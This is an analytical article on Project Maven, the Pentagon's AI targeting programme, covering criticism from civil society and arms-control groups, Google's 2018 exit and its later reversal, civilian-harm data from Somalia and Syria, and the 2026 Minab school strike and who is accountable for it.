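# Criticism of Project Maven and AI-assisted targeting by civil society and arms-control groups

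## What Project Maven is, and the 2018 campaign against Google's part in it

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme, begun in April 2017, that applies artificial intelligence to drone video and other military intelligence. Its best-known product today is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data company Palantir that combines many intelligence feeds and helps users find, rank and process targets. American forces have used Maven's tools in Somalia, Syria and Iran. Since 2018, arms-control campaigners, human rights organisations and scholars have objected that such tools endanger civilians, weaken their users' judgement, leave nobody accountable when a strike goes wrong, and bring autonomous weapons closer. The Pentagon replies that people still make the decisions, and that the software helps them decide faster and better.

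### From flagging objects to processing targets

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the programme because the military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he first assigned the team to field software that would "augment or automate" the handling of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State.

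In the early system, analysts marked objects in stored footage with help from a data-labelling company, and engineers used that footage to train computer-vision models to recognise such objects. The models then scanned new video and raised an alert when they found something in one of 38 classes of object, such as a vehicle, and an analyst decided whether it mattered. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

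The Maven Smart System does much more than Maven did in 2017. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it publicly in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration. The user works from one display instead of eight or nine separate systems. With a few mouse clicks, the user turns an object on the screen into a "detection" that enters a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, including the best aircraft or other asset for attacking the target, and the user chooses one and starts it from the same system. The military calls the whole process, from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result, the kill chain. Maven helped with the beginning of that process in 2017, and the current platform helps with almost all of it, though a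 person still has to approve the strike.

Google worked on Maven under a September 2017 contract and announced its exit in June 2018; Palantir took over the leading commercial role. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make the platform a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. This was an instruction to make the change, although people often date the new status to March. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described it as an instruction on 22 September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that Palantir had said in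 2024 that Maven became a program of record in 2023, when part of it moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon declined to explain the difference, citing operational security.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered.

### The critics and their terms

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Its members include Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition in 2018. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of scholars and is not affiliated with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Airwars records civilian casualties and investigates the strikes that cause them.

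These groups do not all object to the same thing, and much of the dispute is about what kind of system Maven is. Maven is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Maven's critics respond that a formal decision can be meaningless, and they hold Maven to a standard of "meaningful human control", which requires that a person have the time, information and power to judge each use of force. *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026) credits the idea to the civil society group Article 36 and reads it as requiring more than a human backup to automated targeting. One way a human check could fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. An accountability gap arises when harm occurs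 and no person or body can practically be held responsible for it.

The campaigners' standard is based on the law of war, which places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit the harm. An object detector cannot by itself determine whether an attack meets these requirements. It can identify a truck, but a camera often cannot show whether the driver is a fighter or a farm worker.

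### Three letters to Google

Conger and Cameron made Google's role public on 6 March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them it was providing open-source machine-learning software for a pilot project. It said the software "flags images for human review" and was "for non-offensive uses only".

A week later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Sergey Brin, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. (The letter is dated 13 March, but the Campaign has since given the date as 12 March.) Wareham, writing for the Campaign, worried that identifying objects could "quickly blur" into identifying targets for lethal force. Much of the letter recounts what Google's own people had said on the subject. Pichai had said that January that countries needed to "demilitarize AI", and Google DeepMind, the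 company's AI laboratory, had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty banning weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Wareham asked Google to explain its part in Maven, back such a treaty and promise never to help develop fully autonomous weapons, but she did not ask it to leave Maven.

Google employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven in a letter to Pichai, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints in full. It opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in early April 2018, and more than 4,000 by the Campaign's count in May. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that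 this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", since the military could use the software for those purposes once it had it. They answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work only by saying that Google's history and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. That gives Google a reason to worry about its reputation, but does little to address the danger to people under drones.

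ICRAC released the third letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, on 14 May. It was written by Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, who study technology and society at universities in the United States and Britain. More than 700 academics backed it when Asaro made the case in the Guardian that week, in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*. The number was above 800 in a Campaign article of the same month and had reached 1,179 by 25 June. The letter contains the fullest argument of the three.

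1. Maven uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage for analysts, and Google contributes engineering expertise to it as well as open-source code.
2. The United States uses drone surveillance for targeted killings. Some of these, known as signature strikes and pattern-of-life strikes, select people by probabilities drawn from long-range footage and not by their known activities.
3. The legality of these killings is in doubt, and bias affects the choice of victims, most notoriously when the military counts all adult men as militants. More accurate image analysis cannot fix this. It would take accountability to international institutions and a better understanding of the politics on the ground.
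4. By improving the image analysis, Google therefore becomes implicated in the killings.
5. Once commanders regard the algorithms as reliable, they will feel tempted to weaken human review or remove it. The Pentagon already plans to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones.
6. From there it is "just a short step" to authorising drones that kill without human supervision.
7. Google also holds the e-mail, calendars, photographs and movements of people in many countries. If one country's military could combine these with its own surveillance data, Google would be putting its users' lives and rights at risk.

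ICRAC concluded that Google should end the Maven contract, commit not to develop military technology or release personal data for military operations, and pledge to stay out of autonomous weapons and support a ban on them.

Google had already replied to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April. According to the Campaign's *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, Google said that the work was "for non-offensive purposes", that the models used only unclassified data, and that flagging images for human review would save lives and spare people tedious work.

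This is a reasonable answer to the fear of autonomous drones, but it hardly addresses the argument about targeted killing. That argument would hold even if no drone ever acted alone, because people already reviewed the footage before signature strikes and the strikes went ahead. "Non-offensive" was also a generous description, since Work's memo had assigned the software to a military campaign and Cukor had said in 2017 that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), internal e-mails that Gizmodo obtained suggested that Google's plans for the project were more ambitious than it had acknowledged.

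The claim about saving lives is more credible, because tired analysts miss things and a detector that picks up a bus full of passengers could stop a strike. But Cullen, reviewing the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the programme, finds that Maven's builders mainly wanted to protect soldiers and seem to have given civilian casualties little attention.

ICRAC's case is also weak in places. Its letter gives no evidence that commanders who trust an algorithm then dismiss the human reviewer. ICRAC also raised concerns about what Google might do with personal data, but cited no sign that Google intended to do it.

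### What became of ICRAC's predictions

More than eight years on, the critics' claim that later evidence best supports is that labelling objects would feed into killing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's book, reports that during an American raid in Syria in 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Google had announced its departure by then, so the episode supports ICRAC's account of the technology but is not evidence about Google's own code. Shabibi also lists pattern-of-life analysis among Maven's aims. Suchman had named this kind of use as her greatest concern in the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*, where she predicted "further reliance on profiling and guilt by association".

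The prediction about human review is harder to assess. Review has survived as a formal step, and a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. But review may have become less thorough. According to the same article, the platform has cut the time between detecting a target and shooting at it from hours to minutes or less. Stanley told the September conference that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures make hasty review plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how many people examined each target and for how long, which the Pentagon has not published.

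The prediction that Maven was a "short step" from drones that kill without supervision was wrong, or at least premature. Maven has expanded to use more data feeds and cover more of the kill chain, but it remains a decision-support system. No public evidence has emerged that Google merged its users' personal data with military surveillance.

### Google's pledge and its end

The protest worked in the short run. About a dozen employees resigned, and on 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. She said the backlash had been bad for the company. Six days later Google published a set of AI principles, promising not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote that Google would honour the existing contract and conceded,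 much as the employees had argued to her, that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

ICRAC got less than it had asked for, because Google let the contract run out instead of terminating it and remained open to other military work. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, from Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Pichai's examples of such work, which were cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The Campaign welcomed the pledge and kept pressing for support for a treaty. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, Castelino (2018) doubted that the principles would keep Google out of another project like Maven. Their wording supports her doubt, because a ban on technology built mainly to injure people would not have covered Maven if, as Google maintained, it only flagged images for non-offensive purposes.

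On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the change that week. Human Rights Watch told the BBC that AI can "complicate accountability" for battlefield decisions (*Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*). Google defended the change in a blog post.

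In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web reported. More than 580 employees had signed a letter of protest the day before Google confirmed the deal, about a seventh of the number who signed in 2018, and this time management did not back down. Google had withdrawn from a $100 million drone-swarm contest that February after an internal ethics review, and it still says that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The contract does little to enforce that position. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and that Alex Turner, a research scientist at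 Google DeepMind, objected publicly that the company "can't veto usage".

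## Somalia and Syria, 2017 to 2019: did civilian harm change when Maven arrived?

Shabibi's Airwars investigation, published jointly with the news site The Intercept on 18 November 2026, examines what happened to civilians where the American military first used Maven. The Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), combines Manson's reporting on when and where the software was used with Airwars' records of civilian harm. It opens with one strike in Syria, then compares strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there.

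### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Three men were driving through the village in a van. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, and according to Shabibi, human observers missed the van but Maven detected it. The ground commander called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It also blew off the right hand of the third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, and badly injured his left. Barakat told the American public radio network NPR that they were farm labourers going home from an olive press and knew nothing of the raid.

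Nothing in this account suggests that Maven identified the men as fighters or recommended attacking them. People made those judgements, and made them quickly. Michigan Public's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the Pentagon's confidential 2020 report on the strike, which NPR sued to obtain. Troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just engaged combatants, then turn towards the compound. They watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to ward it off. An aircraft then fired warning shots about 15 metres ahead of the van, which would have given a driver doing 15 miles an hour two or three seconds to react. The van kept going and the aircraft hit it. When the men ran, American forces fired on them again. A pilot believed that secondary explosions meant the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what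 had exploded. The military found no weapons, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020).

A vehicle travelling at 15 miles an hour covers 165 metres in about 25 seconds. If Maven had raised its alert by then, the troops had time to give an earlier warning but did not. But NPR's account of the file does not mention Maven, whose part in the raid became public only with Manson's book. It is therefore unclear when the alert came, or whether the troops would have noticed the van without it. Barisha is also poor evidence of automation bias, because nothing published shows that the commander deferred to the software against other evidence.

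The military rejected Barakat's claim. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van had "displayed hostile intent", and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, found the allegations "not credible". Its investigators apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, and Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. After NPR's reporting it opened a second review, and in August 2024 it was "nearing the end" of that work and promising a "final determination" of the men's status, according to Connecticut Public's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). The military never released the results, Shabibi reports. (Its inquiry into the 2026 school strike in Minab was also still unpublished in late October, according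 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).)

This is an accountability gap, but there is little basis for blaming the AI for it. A commander gave the order and aircrew carried it out. The military could have interviewed the survivor in 2020 and could publish its second review now.

### The Somalia figures

Maven's algorithms were still immature when they reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the Pentagon picked Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". Shabibi recounts that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

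Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the strike and death counts from Shabibi's article, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
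| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths 3.2-fold. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 come from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. Applying the new rate to the extra strikes instead gives 46 and 8. By either method, most of the increase comes from the United States striking more often.

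The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker than it first appears. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and just over one in five of 153 is about 31. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a z-score of about 1.1, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would still occur more than a quarter of the time. Rounding does not change this result, since even a second figure just under one in four would give a z-score of only about 1.8. Deaths per strike are harder to test without the record of each strike, because one strike that kills many people can raise the average substantially.

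The two totals in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 civilian deaths in only four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, puts the toll at 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rates "fair" or that American forces have confirmed. Shabibi's totals therefore probably include weaker reports, and "at least" is best read as the low end of what local sources alleged. American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the entire campaign.

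### Why the rise cannot be pinned on Maven

Bot Mutiny lists the other causes that Shabibi names. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

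General Thomas Waldhauser, who then led US Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military pursue targets more rapidly, as The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports. A man involved in the campaign, who had also worked on strikes in Afghanistan, told the same publication that he normally had to satisfy five conditions there before a strike, such as the absence of civilians. He said the requirements in Africa were lower, and he never worked out exactly what they were.

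The Pentagon reported 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 45 in 2018, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Strikes rose 2.5-fold in 2017, though Maven did not arrive until December, and by less than a third in 2018, Maven's first full year. Shabibi's "before" period also includes time under both the stricter and the looser rules, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser ones. A before-and-after comparison would therefore probably show a rise even if Maven had never been used.

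For a while hardly anybody used Maven. Its first algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so their markings flickered, and they flagged everything. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts "very quickly stopped using it". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that the special operators disconnected the software. A Maven contractor then worked alongside them and persuaded them to try it again, and during a live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Maven's delivery date of December 2017 is therefore a poor guide to when it began to influence strikes.

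Maven may have contributed later. Shabibi observes that software meant to find more targets and speed up targeting would be expected to lead to more strikes. But to separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The number of AI-aided strikes is classified, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases.

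The records needed for this comparison may not exist. In a separate investigation with The Independent, Airwars (2026) examined the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When asked about this, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. If that is right, the Pentagon could not make the comparison itself, which is a more serious failing than refusing to publish it.

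### The claim that Maven protects civilians

Maven's defenders say it makes war safer for civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", Bot Mutiny reports. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for delaying the technology and wrote that without the delay, "those ten Afghan civilians would have been alive". Another member, discussing an attack on friendly forces, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Kraus quotes both, and also quotes a Google engineer who had opposed the contract as saying, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

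Kraus answers that software can spot civilians whom people miss, which is plausible but is not evidence that deaths fell. In Somalia, total deaths and deaths per strike both rose, and the share of strikes with reported harm rose or at best held steady. Under the looser rules, the toll might have been even worse without Maven. The figures are too few to rule out a small improvement, and the rule changes could have hidden a larger one. Showing this would take the same comparison between strikes with and without AI that the critics need. The Pentagon is better placed to produce that comparison, and until it does, Palantir's statement describes only what the technology might achieve.

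### What Maven could recognise

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven concern tanks. In early testing, the software correctly identified them 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). These figures come from a feature that Manson wrote for Bloomberg in February 2024, after the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed her the system. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the feature's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a disused tank as a target, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

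Those figures measure how often early software recognised a tank. They don't include how often it mistook something else, such as a civilian truck, for a tank, which matters more for civilian harm. In Somalia, by Kraus's account, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after operators began to find it useful. Manson found that the first generation of models scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%, though Bot Mutiny notes that Shabibi does not tie those rates to Somalia.

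Models struggled in places that looked different from their training footage. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review also mentions trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In a March 2026 interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that engineers gathered new satellite images of Ukraine in 2022 and retrained the algorithms overnight, after which the algorithms began to find targets. She also said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded aboard the autonomous drones she had investigated. None of these accounts gives a success rate for the models in use today, so the tank test is a poor guide to how well Maven now recognizes targets.

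Lucy Suchman and her co-authors objected in ICRAC's letter that more accurate image analysis cannot settle whom it is lawful to kill. That objection would apply even if Maven's image analysis were perfect. Soldiers may attack the people in a vehicle only if those people belong to an enemy force or are taking a direct part in the fighting, and somebody has to infer that from where the vehicle is, when it appears and how it moves.

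Barisha fits her argument well. Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The troops judged who was in it from its route and its failure to stop within seconds, and that judgment remained in dispute. A better detector would have found the same van without helping them identify the men inside. There is considerable evidence that the men were civilians. Michigan Public (2019) reported that analysis of photographs of the van and shrapnel supported Barakat's account of the attack. The Zomia Center, which represents him, has receipts showing that he was transporting olives in the preceding days.

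But troops made this mistake long before Maven. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian casualties, told NPR that the strike looked like one of many in which forces mistook civilians for a threat. Suchman is right that more accurate targeting is not necessarily lawful, but that does not show that software makes the judgement worse.

The Intercept (2019) obtained a document that, together with remarks by a former special operations commander, suggested Africa Command might be classifying every military-aged man it killed in Somalia as a combatant. If so, that would help explain why the command has confirmed so few civilian deaths, and a detector that correctly recognised an adult man would not correct this error.

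## The 2026 Minab school strike: what failed, and who answers for it

Nobody outside the military can say how far Maven contributed to civilian deaths in Somalia and Syria. More information is public about Minab, a town in southern Iran where American missiles hit a primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System. Bloomberg published their account on 18 September, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. The officials are anonymous, and the Pentagon could still contradict them when it publishes its findings.

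### How a school became a first-day target

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building was once inside the base. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases continued to list the compound as a military site even though the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

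In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who put together the strike never saw the notes. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the launch. These specialists help commanders understand who lives and works around a target and how to limit the danger to them. Their number across the Defense Department had fallen by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg linked their absence both to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

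The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026) describes the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran that investigated the attack. The first Tomahawk cruise missile hit the lower floor. Shortly afterwards, a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and missed.

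Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. Minab's prosecutor gave 156 and the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. (The prosecutor's breakdown adds up to 155.) Most other figures are higher:

- at least 165, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), from March;
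- 168, from Iranian state media, in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*;
- at least 175, in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026);
- about 180, in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), from May.

The mission's count of 157 is probably the best of these, since it comes from independent investigators and nearly matches the local prosecutor's count. Airwars has separately spent months recording the victims' names and ages (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026).

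### Maven, bad data and human error

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence on a target, though it is not clear why.

Palantir rejects the third point. A spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. In an interview on 11 October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, attributed the strike to human error (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Early on, anonymous officials had similarly told The New York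 Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause, Gizmodo reported.

These explanations are mostly compatible. All of them include the stale listing, and trusting software to perform a check it does not perform is a human error. Maven may have processed its inputs as designed, as Palantir says, even if its users would have been more careful without it, as the officials say. The accounts do rule out the popular theory that an AI picked out a school by itself, because the military had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility before anyone put it into Maven.

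The disagreement is about who should have made sure users knew what Maven did not check. Neither Palantir's statement nor Bloomberg's sources settle that question, but training materials or the wording displayed beside a recommended target might.

Maven's users seem to have skipped looking for contrary evidence because they assumed that the software had already done so. This error also differs a little from automation bias as researchers usually define it. Nothing published suggests that the users had the 2019 remarks in front of them and preferred the software's recommendation. A warning to "keep a human in the loop" does little to prevent such an error, because humans were in the loop and each could assume that the checking had happened elsewhere.

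After the strike, Palantir added features that "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. They show that such a check was feasible and suggest that Maven previously lacked one that some users believed it had, though adding them isn't an admission of fault. Whether they would have saved the school depends on what data they can access. The analyst's remarks were in an unconnected system and would still have been missed, but an ordinary online map would have been enough. Users who wrongly trusted Maven to catch errors before may trust it more now that it sometimes does. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was putting civilian protection at the centre of its message to Washington.

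The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the account of CNN's sources, who said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If this account is right, the most important decision was to ignore those warnings, which was not an innocent mistake about software, although junior staff may have trusted Maven.

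In the second report, published by Ynetnews as *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), Reuters wrote that the UN mission found the United States had acted on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other coverage of the mission's findings does not mention a commander. If this detail is correct, someone had a specific reason to strike that day, and the old database entry only partly explains the strike.

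### What 86 seconds per target can show

Critics often point to the speed of the campaign. According to Torpey, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is ten times what the military could process before Maven, according to Just Security. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, which can seem to prove that nobody could have checked them properly.

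But that figure assumes a single queue, with one target under review at a time. Twenty queues running in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target. It also assumes that all the review took place after the war began. The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours they work, divided by the number of targets, so preparation matters as much as staffing:

| Reviewers, each taking separate targets | All 1,000 targets reviewed within 24 hours | The same targets reviewed over two weeks of eight-hour days |
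|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets or when they started. The 24-hour rate is nearly irrelevant to the Minab strike. The missiles hit the school on the first morning, so planners must have chosen it before the fighting began, and the building had been in the same place for years. The analyst's remarks would have stayed in the same unconnected system even if the war had moved more slowly.

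The pace of the strikes could still have prevented a last check on the school. Bloomberg's sources said that the demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time for additional confirmations, and that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The New York Times (2026) also noted that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. However, even with a single queue, there was time for the most important check, a look at Google Maps that takes less than a minute, but no one had the job of making it.

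The staffing cuts support the critics' case more strongly than the 86-second figure does. If Maven let Central Command process ten times as many targets, and the command also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, the team's available time per target fell by a factor of 100. The team probably never reviewed every target, so this measures its capacity, not its actual practice. With two weeks' notice, ten specialists could have given each of the 1,000 targets about an hour. One specialist would have had seven minutes per target, with no time for anything else. The department made those cuts by choice, not because any software required them.

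The published target counts differ partly because they measure different things. Torpey writes that American forces "hit" the first 1,000 targets, while Just Security says they "selected" them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a total of 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours and said xAI's chatbot Grok had played a part in the work.

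These numbers are consistent if American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and another 1,000 over the next three. The later pace, about 330 a day, is close to the campaign's average of about 340, which also follows from the White House total in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Another count in circulation is nearly 2,000 in 48 hours, but that would leave almost no strikes for the third and fourth days. It probably either includes targets selected but not yet struck or is the four-day total assigned to the wrong period.

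### Is there an accountability gap?

The best-known version of the accountability-gap argument is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which is about autonomous weapons. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that it is unfair to blame the programmer for choices the machine was built to make by itself, especially if the programmer warned the buyer of its limits, or to blame the commander for what no commander could predict or control. He also argued that punishing a machine is meaningless, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

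The law professor Rebecca Crootof made the argument in legal terms in *War Torts* (2016). An autonomous weapon could destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and then nobody would have committed a war crime. Crootof proposed making states pay for such harm even when no individual is guilty.

Neither argument applies directly to Maven, because it does not fire at targets it has chosen itself. People approved the strike on the school. But a similar gap could arise if many people each made a modest mistake, none serious enough to punish. Just Security argues that command, state and individual criminal responsibility all still apply when forces use AI, but concedes that AI may make them harder to exercise. Minab is a good case for deciding between these views because the chain of people and organisations involved is unusually well known.

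The analyst bears the least responsibility because they noticed the changes and wrote them down seven years before the strike. An inquiry could fairly examine whether the rules also required the analyst to enter the changes in the main database, and whether the analyst had any way to do so.

The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command, according to the Times report cited by Gizmodo. Investigators were also examining the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images of potential targets. Officials at either agency could face discipline or questions from Congress. But keeping an outdated record is normally negligence, which is not a war crime. It would take more evidence to show that someone knew the record was wrong and let a strike depend on it.

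Palantir could be held responsible under its contract and for the design of its software. The contract appears to make the government responsible for data quality. For design claims, the US Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor can escape liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If a court applied that rule here, much would depend on whether Palantir had told the military that Maven did not check for outdated records.

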